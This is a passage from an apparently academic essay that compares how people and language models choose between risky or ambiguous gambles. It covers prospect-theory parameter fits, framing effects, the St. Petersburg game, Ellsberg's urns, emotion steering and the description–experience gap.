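where W is the size of the stakes. Zeif and Yechiam found loss aversion only at the larger stakes, so γ is probably positive in people. A model might face different stakes, which is easy to correct for. It might also have a different γ, so that larger stakes make it no more cautious, or it might have no process that connects losses with caution at all. Adjusting for the stakes would then give the wrong prediction.

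Even though testing an existing language model is cheap and usually harmless, studying people can still be useful, partly because nobody can test everything. Twenty possible gains, 20 losses, 10 probabilities, 10 wordings and 10 kinds of user already make 400,000 prompts, and these cover only simple gambles. Some situations are also hard to stage, such as managing real savings for several weeks during a market crash. If we knew the mechanism, we could work out which untested cases should resemble the tested ones.

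Another reason is that a developer planning next year's model cannot observe its behaviour yet, so Khosrowi's objection applies in full. Researchers can only check whether earlier models had the mechanism and judge whether it will survive further training. Steel warns that an intervention can change the system a prediction relies on. In a Malaysian village, irrigation allowed a second rice harvest each year and at first made everyone better off. But landowners then needed to harvest quickly and rented machines, so labourers lost wages. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to stop refusing good bets, the old account of why it refused them may no longer apply.

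Human research can also suggest what to test in language models, and this does not require a shared mechanism. *Causal Disanalogy I* distinguishes experiments meant to reveal causes shared by animals and people from the use of animals as "Hypothetical Analog Models", which are a source of ideas. If a researcher tests a model for loss aversion and does not find it, little time is lost. The main drawback is that a list of human biases omits errors that people do not make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

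### Does the test measure the same thing?

Comparing mechanisms in people and models makes sense only if the test has *construct validity* for both, meaning that it measures the general ability or trait it is supposed to measure. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, warns that a test can have construct validity for people but not for AI systems, because it was designed for minds that cannot memorise as much text. Animal research raises the same concern. In *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) point out that comparisons between species are meaningful only if the tasks capture differences in cognition rather than in other things that affect performance. *Thinking Animals* also observes that giving several species the same task is not necessarily "giving the same test".

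A model's success on a test can even cast doubt on what the test shows about people. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) used a test of how people understand man-made objects, which psychologists had linked to experience of the physical world. GPT-4 answered much as people did, but GPT-3 did not. If GPT-4 lacked such experience, people's answers do not necessarily show that they rely on it.

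The simplest check is to change the wording of a task. The 2025 lecture describes puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" When researchers scrambled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse. These models are now old, but the check remains useful because if a change lowers a model's scores but doesn't affect people's, the original puzzle probably did not measure the same ability in both.

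The order of the options can matter as well. Suppose a model accepts the coin flip 80 per cent of the time when "accept" comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. A researcher who used only one order would find either a taste for gambling or a dislike of it. If the position adds a fixed amount s to the log-odds of choosing an option, and v is the model's preference for accepting, then

log-odds of accepting = v + s (listed first) or v − s (listed second).

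Averaging the two gives v = 0.49, which corresponds to accepting 62 per cent of the time. Order affects people too, but experimenters usually give different people different orders, so the effect averages out.

Financial incentives are harder to match between people and models. In many experiments on people, researchers pick one of the participant's choices at random and pay it out, which gives the participant a reason to answer truthfully. A model cannot spend money, and telling it that the stakes are real changes the prompt without creating real stakes. It may also be unclear whether the model is choosing for itself, advising the user or predicting what most people would do. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by asking people the same hypothetical question, or by asking both people and the model to advise somebody else. They could also create stakes within a task, for instance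 by letting a model gamble with a limited budget that it needs to finish its work.

*Measurement invariance* is the formal requirement that a test relates to a trait in the same way in two groups. In a simple version, the answer x to one question is

x = a + k·t + e,

where t is the trait, such as a liking for risk, k is how strongly the answer reflects it, a is a baseline and e is random error. If a differs between people and models, their average answers can differ even when the trait is equally strong. If k differs, the same difference in the trait produces different changes in the answers. If k is zero for models, the question does not measure the trait in them at all.

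Suppose a model has no preference for or against risk but tends to agree with whatever it reads. On a scale from 1 to 5, it might give 4 to "I enjoy taking risks" and also 4 to "I avoid risks". The first answer alone would make it look adventurous. Reversing the score of the second statement, so that 4 becomes 2, gives a neutral average of 3. Researchers would still need to check that the questionnaire predicts how the model gambles. Shah and Varma note that researchers have paid almost no attention to whether models' scores on different tests correlate, although such correlations are central to the study of human intelligence.

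To estimate k, researchers need to compare many individuals, and with language models it is not obvious what counts as an individual. A thousand answers from one model all come from the same network, so they resemble a thousand answers from one person who forgets each question after answering it, rather than answers from a thousand people.

Suppose a model refuses the flip 60 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation σ of 15 percentage points. With m wordings and n answers to each, the standard error of the estimated average is roughly

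√(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)),

where p is the average refusal rate. A thousand answers to one wording leave an error of about 15 points, however precise they look. Fifty answers to each of 20 wordings, which is also a thousand in total, reduce it to about 4.

Testing more wordings tells us more about one model, but not about a population. Suppose there are two almost identical coin-flip bets, and people and the model each refuse either bet 60 per cent of the time. If people have stable attitudes, about 60 per cent of them will refuse both. If each answer from the model comes from a separate conversation, it will refuse both in only 36 per cent of pairs. The averages are the same, but only the people show consistent individual differences. Bastos and Taylor ran 720 trials but reported the results for each bird separately, because they had only six kea. Testing several models helps, but models with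 similar training text, or from the same developer, are not fully independent of each other.

### Five grades of evidence

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of inferring from animals to people and concludes that an inference is more reliable the more directly it establishes that animals and people have similar mechanisms. Evidence about people and language models can be graded similarly, assuming the test measures the same thing in both.

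1. The same average answer. People and the model both refuse the $100/$50 flip 60 per cent of the time. This licenses a prediction about that flip, asked in a similar way of the same model. It does not license one about other amounts, since a weight on losses and a limit on losses can both produce it.

2. The same pattern as the problem's numbers vary. Refusals fall in the same way in both as the gain rises or the loss shrinks. This would rule out the $40 limit and license predictions for untried amounts between the tested ones. Predictions outside that range are much riskier. Even with people, someone who had extended the loss aversion found at $100 down to $6 would have been wrong.

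3. The same errors on new material. The model makes the human mistakes in freshly written problems, so it is unlikely to have taken the answers from its training text. This licenses a prediction of the same mistakes on other subjects with the same structure, such as insurance instead of investments. Correct answers are less useful here. In visual puzzles described in the 2025 lecture, people who got the answer right stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, did so only about 70 per cent of the time, although the rule that a model states may not be the one it used.

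4. The same response to a manipulation on which rival accounts disagree. Considering gains first makes people less loss averse, as Mrkva and colleagues reported. If a model refuses bets because its chain of thought usually starts with the losses, making it start with the gains should also reduce its refusals. If it follows a fixed limit, the order should make no difference. Both versions should mention the same gains and losses, so that the instruction does not hint at the desired answer. A match licenses predictions about what will strengthen or weaken the behaviour. More data of the same kind would not be a substitute, because rival accounts sometimes make identical predictions for every question in an experiment, as happens with probability judgements.

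5. Internal causes that play the same role. Researchers might find an activation pattern that tracks the size of a possible loss, strengthen it by steering, and see whether refusals rise as they do when people give losses more weight. Following Steel, they would not need to trace the whole process, only a stage that the decision depends on. This licenses predictions for situations unlike any tested, as long as the same cause operates there, and for a later model if researchers find the cause in it too. The human half of the comparison is the weaker one, because researchers can rarely change a single cause inside a person's brain. Shah and Varma also think that research on the inner workings of models often looks at details too small to explain thought. An activation pattern with a clear role in a decision would partly meet this objection.

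A model can fail at the first grade and still share a mechanism with people. Suppose people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains and a model weighs them only 1.3 times as heavily. Most people would then refuse a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100, while the model would accept it. Yet both might, for the same reason, become less cautious when they consider the gains first. In Khosrowi's terms, the process would be the same and only a parameter would differ. Researchers who compared only average answers would wrongly conclude that the human finding was useless.

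## Do models choose between gambles with known odds as people do?

Prospect theory summarizes a person's choices between many gambles in three numbers. Researchers can estimate the same numbers for a model, which allows a closer comparison than checking whether the person and the model give the same answer about one bet on a coin flip.

### Prospect theory as a formula

Prospect theory gives each win or loss of x dollars a value:

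v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses.

The exponent σ sets how quickly extra money loses value. Winning $100 is worth twice as much as winning $50 if σ is 1, but 1.59 times as much if σ is 0.67. At 0.67, a sure $50 is therefore worth more than an even chance of $100. The same exponent applies to losses, so an even chance of losing $100 is then more attractive than a sure loss of $50. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, and at λ = 1 a loss counts as much as a gain of the same size.

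The third number, γ, describes how people distort probabilities. A probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.685, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 17 per cent and a 90 per cent chance gets 77 per cent, so rare outcomes get too much weight and likely ones too little. A γ well above 1 gives rare outcomes almost no weight.

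A gamble with one gain and one loss is worth w(p)v(gain) + w(q)v(loss), where p and q are their probabilities. In our coin flip both probabilities are ½, so both weights are the same and cancel out. A person should therefore accept the $100/$50 flip exactly when 100^σ is greater than λ × 50^σ, which simplifies to

2^σ > λ.

### Seven models and 35 pairs of lotteries

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated σ, λ and γ for seven models. They used 35 pairs of lotteries that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, had designed for experiments in Vietnamese villages. In each of the first 14 pairs, the safer option offers a 30 per cent chance of $40, and $10 otherwise. The riskier option offers a 10 per cent chance of a larger prize, and $5 otherwise. The larger prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over the 14 pairs. Someone who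 chooses the riskier option only when its prize is very large might dislike risk or might give little weight to a 10 per cent chance. The next 14 pairs, in which the larger prize is the more likely one, help to distinguish between these explanations.

Only the last seven pairs involve losses, so λ depends mostly on them. In one, the choice is between an even chance of winning or losing $4 and an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. Someone who compared only expected values would take the safer option only in the first of these seven pairs. Someone with the villagers' average parameters would take the safer option in the first four.

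Wang and colleagues put each question to each model 256 times. They then looked for the parameters that best explained the answers, assuming that the probability of choosing the safer option K over the riskier option U is

P(K) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_K − V_U))),

where V is the value that prospect theory gives each option. They set two conditions for a reliable fit. The predicted and actual choice rates had to differ by no more than 0.20 on average, and a measure called McFadden's R² had to be at least 0.10. This R² is 0 if the theory predicts the choices no better than tossing a coin, and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty.

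The last column of the table, calculated from the formula for v(x), gives the smallest win that would make an even chance of losing $50 acceptable.

| | σ | λ | γ | Average error | R² | Win needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese villagers | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | $212 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | under $1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | $17 |
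| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | under $1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | $181 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | $69 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | $1,111 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | $113 |

The villagers' parameters imply rejecting the $100/$50 flip, since 2^0.670 is 1.59, which is less than 2.63. Qwen2.5-32B's parameters imply accepting it, since 1.51 is more than 1.21. Gemini-2.5-Flash's imply narrowly rejecting it, since 1.41 is just below 1.50.

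Prospect theory failed both conditions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, so the parameters fitted to those models mean little. But passing did not make a model humanlike. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest average error, yet its parameters describe somebody who ignores losses and hardly notices small chances. The R² condition is also easy to meet, since a theory that correctly predicted a 70:30 split on every question would score 0.12. The λ values of 0.01 and 4.00 seem to be the limits of the range the fitting procedure searched, so we can conclude only that the best values lay at or beyond those limits.

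The formula for P(K) also has no separate term for how consistently a model chooses, so σ reflects both consistency and attitude to risk. In the first pair of lotteries, the expected values are $19 and $11.30. With undistorted probabilities, the formula predicts the safer option more than 99.9 per cent of the time when σ = 1, and 78 per cent of the time when σ = 0.5. A model that chose by expected value alone but made errors a fifth of the time would therefore look risk-averse. Some of the low σ values in the table could reflect inconsistency rather than risk aversion.

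Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, did include terms for consistency, and they found that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of formula. They fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same choices by 360 people. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave a σ of 0.04, which is extreme aversion to risk, and the other gave 0.87. Ge and colleagues warn that λ and consistency are hard to separate when only losses are at stake, and they caution against treating such parameters as precise estimates.

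### Which people?

The comparison also depends on which human estimate of λ is used. The villagers' 2.63 is higher than the averages of 1.955 and 1.31 from the two meta-analyses mentioned earlier, and Tanaka and colleagues found that people in richer villages were less loss averse. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which tried to induce loss aversion in two models by showing them such findings, also lists an estimate of 1.07. Yechiam and Zeif obtained it by reanalysing the data behind Brown, Imai and colleagues' 1.955, and it covers only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no fixed order.

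With λ = 1.31 and the villagers' σ, people would also accept the coin flip. Qwen2.5-32B's λ of 1.21 is therefore less than half the human value by one benchmark and close to it by another. I would put little weight on any claim that a model is more or less loss averse than people unless the people and models faced the same lotteries.

### Words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with words. To estimate the probability a model attached to a word such as "likely", they had it choose between a "likely" win of $100 and a p per cent chance of $100, and looked for the p at which it chose each option half the time. People in an earlier study put "likely" at 80 per cent. Qwen2.5-32B chose as if "likely" meant 65 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B chose as if it meant 5 per cent, well below the 20 per cent estimated from the same model's choices for "unlikely".

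They used these values to pick pairs of phrases to replace the original odds, though the match was sometimes poor. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10 and 90 per cent, but their measured values, scaled to add up to 100, are 32 and 68.

When five open models took the test again, λ stayed at 0.01 throughout for Llama-3.1-8B but changed considerably for the other four. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 0.95 when words described the safer option in every pair and 2.01 when they described the riskier one. By the 2^σ rule, the model would accept our coin flip in the first case and refuse it in the second. The fit of prospect theory also changed. With exact numbers, the theory had met both conditions for Qwen2.5-32B but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-14B. When words described both options, it met both conditions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and neither for Qwen2.5-32B.

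Part of this instability probably comes from the measurement. In one version, words replaced numbers only in the 28 pairs without losses. Mistral-7B's λ still fell from 0.57 to 0.01, although the seven questions about losses had not changed. The model's earlier answers, which the prompt included, may have influenced its later ones, or the fitting procedure may have changed λ to compensate for changes in σ and γ. In either case, the drop in λ would not show that words altered how the model weighs losses.

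### Did the ban on calculation create the resemblance?

The five open models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash could reason, but were prompted not to calculate expected values. Wang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that economists ask people for quick, intuitive answers, but acknowledge that it may artificially limit the models.

The ban matters because these lotteries have different expected values, so a model that calculates them can answer each question without any of the distortions that prospect theory describes. A villager who answers quickly may be unable to calculate them, but a model told "do not calculate expected values" could infer that the experimenter wants some other answer.

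Models look less like people when they can reason before answering. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models room to reason about 50:50 gambles for up to £12. Five took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower. Estimates of λ for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found a λ of about 1 in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that maximises expected value, while human choices correlated at only 0.14.

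GPT-5-Nano, a relative of GPT-5-Mini, had a λ between 1.005 and 1.04 when allowed to calculate, compared with 4.00 for GPT-5-Mini under the ban. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and lotteries differ, but it fits the idea that the ban caused much of the apparent loss aversion. Even under the ban, GPT-5-Mini did not closely resemble people, because its λ was far above any of the human averages. Giving one model the same 35 pairs with and without the ban would test the ban's effect.

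Conversational models, which developers have not trained for mathematical reasoning, do not reliably choose as people do either. Ge and colleagues found that these models were more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether the problem involved gains or losses. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human choices most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42.

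Prospect theory still gave the best fit for eight of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested. This was partly because most models took the sure amount when both options had the same expected value, and prospect theory can account for that preference with a σ below 1 and no loss aversion. A model can therefore fit prospect theory well without weighing losses as people do.

Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to 50. When models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment had rated them about equally. Theories of choice based on these ratings did not reliably explain the models' decisions better than theories based on money. If anticipated feelings cause loss aversion in people, there is little sign here that they do so in models.

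A model's caution may also depend on whom it is choosing for. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real survey respondents from four cities and asked the models to play them. Both models were more risk-averse than the respondents. The prompt told the models to compare the expected income with the potential risks, which may have made them more cautious. So models could show little loss aversion in their own choices and still exaggerate other people's caution.

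### The same odds in different stories

Payne was more favourable to prospect theory, concluding that it often anticipates how models choose. Payne used seven scenarios, each offering half a point for certain, a 50 per cent chance of one point, or a 25 per cent chance of two. One version described the points as gains and the other as losses prevented. According to prospect theory, people should take more risks in the loss version.

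The effect was clearest in a scenario about a sports match with two minutes left. The models chose the riskiest tactic 86 per cent of the time when their team was 15 points behind, and 1 per cent of the time when the score was level. In two crises over disputed territory, they chose the middle option about 75 per cent of the time in the loss version, compared with 45 and 33 per cent in the gain version. But the effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models took the secure job 87 per cent of the time when their industry was in decline and 42 per cent when they had a chance to advance. The wording made hardly any difference in the merger scenario described earlier.

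Many of these choices make sense without prospect theory. A coach whose team is level can win with a guaranteed half-point lead, so gambling only reduces the chance of winning. A coach who is 15 points behind gains nothing by keeping the deficit from growing by half a point. The tactics have the same expected points but different chances of winning. Similarly, taking a secure job is sensible advice for someone whose industry is collapsing, and a model may treat defending occupied territory as more legitimate than acquiring more. The story changes what the outcomes are worth, so these results cannot show that merely describing an outcome as a loss caused the change.

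Payne also tried to remove the story by stating the problem in mathematical notation. GPT-4o and o3 then rated the options equal in 396 of 400 answers, across both the gain and loss versions. However, the prompt defined the value of a change Δ as V(Δ) = Δ, so gains and losses counted equally and in proportion to their size. That definition rules out the value function that prospect theory proposes. When the two models had to pick one option, they always took the certain half-point. This could be risk aversion, but the certain option was also listed first.

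Payne tested a different part of the theory from Wang and colleagues, so they disagree less than they seem to. Payne's scenarios never combine a possible gain with a possible loss. In a choice between losses alone, λ multiplies the value of every option and cancels out, so the scenarios cannot reveal loss aversion. They test whether models take more risks over losses than over gains, which varies between generations of models, as *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found for the GPT series.

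Calculation also plays a different role in the two designs. In Wang and colleagues' lotteries, a model can choose by working out the expected values. In Payne's scenarios the expected values are always equal, so the model needs another reason to choose, and the story provides one. This would explain why the wording influenced o3 in several scenarios, even though o3 usually did the calculation, but did not influence the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues studied, which chose between options with unequal expected values. Someone predicting a model's advice may therefore find it useful to check whether the arithmetic favours one option. If it does, as in our coin flip, a model with room to reason will probably choose that option.

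### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected value should pay any price to play, but people typically offer only a few dollars.

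*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a gamble. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount, with a median of $10. At 0, 25 did, with a median of $20.

Very different processes could produce this human-looking answer. The game is about 300 years old, and a model could have learned from text that a reasonable answer is a small number. A value function that flattens as payoffs grow would also give a small number. With the villagers' σ of 0.67 and undistorted probabilities, the game is worth about $7.60. Or the model might name a modest price for any unfamiliar game.

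Huang and colleagues changed the game in four ways to separate such possibilities. The most revealing change was to stop it after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars (about $1 million) if no heads had appeared. Each toss still adds $1 to the expected value and the final prize adds another $1, for a total of $21. Depending on the temperature, 25 or 26 of the 28 models now followed the mathematics, in most cases by offering exactly $21.

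Yet the shortened game can never pay more than the original. The two pay the same unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, in which case the original pays at least twice as much. Because the median offer for the original was $10, at least 11 models must have offered more for the shortened game. No consistent way of valuing money, human or purely mathematical, gives that result. The most likely explanation is that the models calculated an answer when there was a finite one and gave a plausible small number when there was not.

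In the second change, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price per game. About half of the models offered $100 a game, the most the player could afford for all 100 games. Huang and colleagues call this "computationally rational", but a player who paid that price would have only a 1 or 2 per cent chance of getting the money back.

The other two changes were to the player's wealth and job. When the player's wealth rose from $100 to $10,000, only five models raised their offers moderately, as Huang and colleagues expected people to, and 13 offered nearly everything or gave other extreme answers. When the player was a crop sorter, a nurse or an IT manager, only four to six models offered more for each better-paid job. Most of the others offered the same amount for all three jobs or varied their offers in no sensible order.

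At most three models could have shown the expected human pattern in all four tests, because no more than three avoided the mathematical answer in the 20-toss game.

That pattern is open to question, because Huang and colleagues took it from earlier research and did not give people the same prompts. They count a response to the 20-toss limit as humanlike only if the offer falls. But the limit matters in about one in a million games, so a person might reasonably leave the offer unchanged. The inconsistent prices for the two games are better evidence, because they don't depend on assumptions about what people would do.

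Attempts to make the models more humanlike changed their offers more easily than their pattern of responses. Adding "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of humanlike results from 13 to 27 out of 112 at a temperature of 0. In three pairs of Qwen models, the versions trained to follow instructions made lower offers than those without this training in about half of the comparisons, but came closer to the human pattern in only about a quarter. Asking models for the expected value first had the opposite effect to forbidding them to calculate it, and raised the number that followed the mathematical limit in the 100-game version from 15 to 22.

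## What do models do when the odds are unknown?

The gambles in the last section all had stated odds. Someone deciding whether to invest in a new company has no such numbers, and neither does a model advising them. Psychologists study this situation by asking people to bet once without knowing the odds, or by letting them learn the odds through repeated play.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known test in 1961. In the version given in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins a prize if correct. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins.

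Let p be the probability that a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, p must be less than ½. If they also prefer it when betting on black, 1 − p must be less than ½, so p must be more than ½. No probability satisfies both conditions. Someone who only suspected that the unknown urn was short of red balls would prefer that urn when betting on black. An experimenter therefore needs both bets to show *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of the unknown odds themselves.

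One explanation is that people consider every possible mix of balls and give extra weight to the worst case. If the weight on the worst case is α, and losing is worth nothing, a bet on the unknown urn is worth

α × 0 + (1 − α) × u(prize),

while the same bet on the known urn is worth ½ × u(prize). A person should then choose the known urn whenever α is more than ½. With equal prizes, someone with α = 0.51 and someone with α = 0.9 would both choose it every time. We could tell them apart by raising the prize on the unknown urn. If the known urn pays $30 and utility is just money, one of them would switch at about $31 and the other only at $150.

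In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) used richer choices to test how well people fit such theories. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget between three accounts in each of 50 rounds, with changing prices. One account had a one-in-three chance of paying off, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two in three. Another 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that all three chances were equal. The researchers scored how closely each person's choices fitted a theory. A score of 0.95 meant that inconsistent choices wasted up to 5 per cent of the budget.

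On this measure, people were as consistent with expected utility under ambiguity as under risk, but under ambiguity nobody fitted it perfectly and only 28.6 per cent scored above 0.9. Theories that allow several possible probabilities could raise this share to at most 68.2 per cent, so ambiguity attitudes probably explain some of the misfit. The best-fitting α was usually just above ½, which indicates mild ambiguity aversion. The worst-case theory fitted 42.9 per cent of people better than theories with a single set of probabilities did, and 44.8 per cent worse.

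Measured ambiguity aversion also depends on how experimenters pay people. Dembo and colleagues cite a finding that a common method, paying out one randomly chosen bet, roughly halves the ambiguity aversion measured with Ellsberg's urns. This method can remove the ambiguity, because a person who bets once on red and once on black from the unknown urn, and knows that a coin flip will decide which bet counts, has exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning.

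### Near-total preference for the known urn

*Sparks of Rationality* gave a version of the test to open models: Qwen3 models of two sizes, two Llama 3.1 models and two versions of Olmo-3-7B. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won a prize that varied between questions, such as $30. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, which the paper describes as far stronger ambiguity aversion than is typical of people. The Olmo model without reasoning seemed neutral only because it mostly followed the order in which the urns appeared.

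The comparison with people is less secure than it looks. Only red balls won, so a model that treated the unknown urn as having fewer red balls would give the same answers as an ambiguity-averse one. As the example with α shows, even a very slight preference for the known urn can lead a model to choose it every time. The experimenters also always took the model's most likely next token, which can turn a 60:40 leaning into the same answer every time. To compare the strength of the preference, they would need to measure how much more the unknown urn must pay before a model chooses it. A recent collection of human data, *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), records how much people stake as well as what they choose, and experiments with models could do the same.

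Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave Ellsberg-style gambles to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how reliably they chose the option with the highest expected utility, rather than their ambiguity aversion. Helzner points out that the method cannot represent Ellsberg's pattern because it assumes a single set of probabilities. The paper's simulations also showed that choices under unknown odds reveal little about beliefs and values separately.

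If a model gives red a 50 per cent chance in both urns, the expected values are equal, and something else has to decide between them, as in Payne's scenarios. A preference for the known urn is therefore compatible with the other results in *Sparks of Rationality*. With reasoning, the models' preferences were more consistent (a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and they mostly followed expected value when the odds were known.

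### Does sadness have the same effect?

Sadness reportedly reduces ambiguity aversion in people. *Sparks of Rationality* cites a 2016 experiment by Baillon, Koellinger and Treffers for this effect and tests whether it also occurs in language models. This test is potentially better evidence than a match between average human and model choices, because it measures how choices respond to a manipulation.

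The experimenters made models "sad" either by prompting them to pretend to feel sad, with examples of sad statements, or by steering them with a vector derived from texts that people had labelled by emotion. In the smaller Qwen3 model, with reasoning switched on, the prompt slightly increased the preference for the known urn. Steering reduced that preference, especially when the prize was large, and a stronger vector reduced it further. Steering also reduced it in the Olmo reasoning model. The larger Qwen3 model's results were erratic. The human effect therefore appeared in two reasoning models, and only with steering.

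Even there, sadness may not be the cause. If a model chooses the known urn close to 100 per cent of the time before steering, almost any change will be a fall. Strong steering can also disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that chose at random would pick the known urn half the time, just like one that is neutral about ambiguity. For example, when the experimenters steered the larger Qwen3 model towards fear, it repeatedly lost track of the question while choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. They could check for this disruption by steering with an unrelated vector of the same strength. They could also reduce the known urn to 20 red balls out of 50. A model that was neutral about ambiguity should then usually choose the unknown urn, while a confused one would still choose it about half the time.

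Fear tends to make people take fewer risks, and it had the same effect on the smaller Qwen3 model, whether induced by a prompt or by steering. But with a prompt, the model almost never gambled, even when the prompt called for only mild fear. It rejected coin flips across the whole range tested, including one with a $14 win against a $5 loss. Steering had a more moderate effect, raising λ from about 1 to about 1.5 as the vector became stronger. Someone who predicted from the human finding that a frightened-sounding prompt would make a model "somewhat more cautious" would therefore be wrong about nearly every favourable bet, despite predicting the correct direction.

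A match in direction is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If an unrelated process is equally likely to push choices either way, one match can at most double the odds that the mechanism is shared. Models can learn from their training text that people avoid risks when frightened. In one chain of thought, the larger Qwen3 model reasoned that being scared might make it more risk-averse, and chose accordingly. The effect of sadness on bets with unknown odds is much less well known, which may be why prompting did not reproduce it.

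Sometimes the effect was even the reverse of the one in people. Steering towards anger increased support for welfare payments, whereas anger reduces it in people. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it, but every model tested did the opposite. On average, the smaller Qwen3 model would sell everyday objects for $5.17 but pay $7.89 for them.

### Reading about odds and discovering them

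A player who avoids an unfamiliar option gives up little in a single bet between equally good urns. Over many rounds, the player can give up a lot by never finding out whether the option is better. People who learn the odds from experience also treat rare events differently from people who read the odds.

One gamble wins 1 point with a 90 per cent chance and loses 10 points with a 10 per cent chance, so it loses 0.1 points on average. The alternative is to get nothing for certain. People with the Vietnamese villagers' prospect-theory parameters should refuse the gamble if they are told these odds, since they give the 10 per cent chance a weight of 17 per cent. But in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people who played for 100 rounds without being told the odds chose the gamble 71 per cent of the time. When the payoffs were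 reversed, so that the gamble usually lost 1 point but sometimes won 10, people chose it only 28 per cent of the time, although it now gained points on average. People give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience, which is called the *description–experience gap*.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash seemed to share the second half of this pattern. They chose the bad gamble 74 to 90 per cent of the time and the good one 14 to 49 per cent, depending on the model and how it received its history.

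The simple rule of always picking whatever paid more in the last round could produce these numbers. A player following it will choose the bad gamble 90 per cent of the time and the good one 10 per cent, without weighing probabilities. Across four tasks, this rule matched between 78 and 91 per cent of the models' choices, compared with 67 per cent of people's.

People and models differed more clearly in how they behaved after a rare event. The models reacted strongly in the next round and then behaved almost as if the event had never happened. People were least influenced by it three rounds later, after which its influence gradually grew again. People also reacted oddly to surprise. Those who had just avoided the bad gamble chose it next 58 per cent of the time if they saw it lose 10 points, but only 48 per cent if they saw it win 1. Horowitz and Plonsky found no such effect in either model.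 The models therefore matched people only on average, and those averages would be a poor guide to what a model does just after a market crash.

Ge and colleagues tested newer models by replacing the stated odds with a written list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All 20 models chose differently when they saw a list than when the odds were stated. The difference was modest for the leading reasoning models but large for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models.

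In their results, even people do not show the usual human gap. For the human participants, γ (which is above 1 only if rare events get too little weight) rose from 0.79 with stated odds to 0.92 with lists. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 0.81 to 0.99. Both came closer to weighting probabilities correctly, but neither underweighted rare events. A likely reason is that they could see the whole record, whereas people who play round by round have to remember it. For GPT-4.1, γ fell from 2.17 to 0.74, so the human finding would have been misleading for that model.

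### Is the learning non-human?

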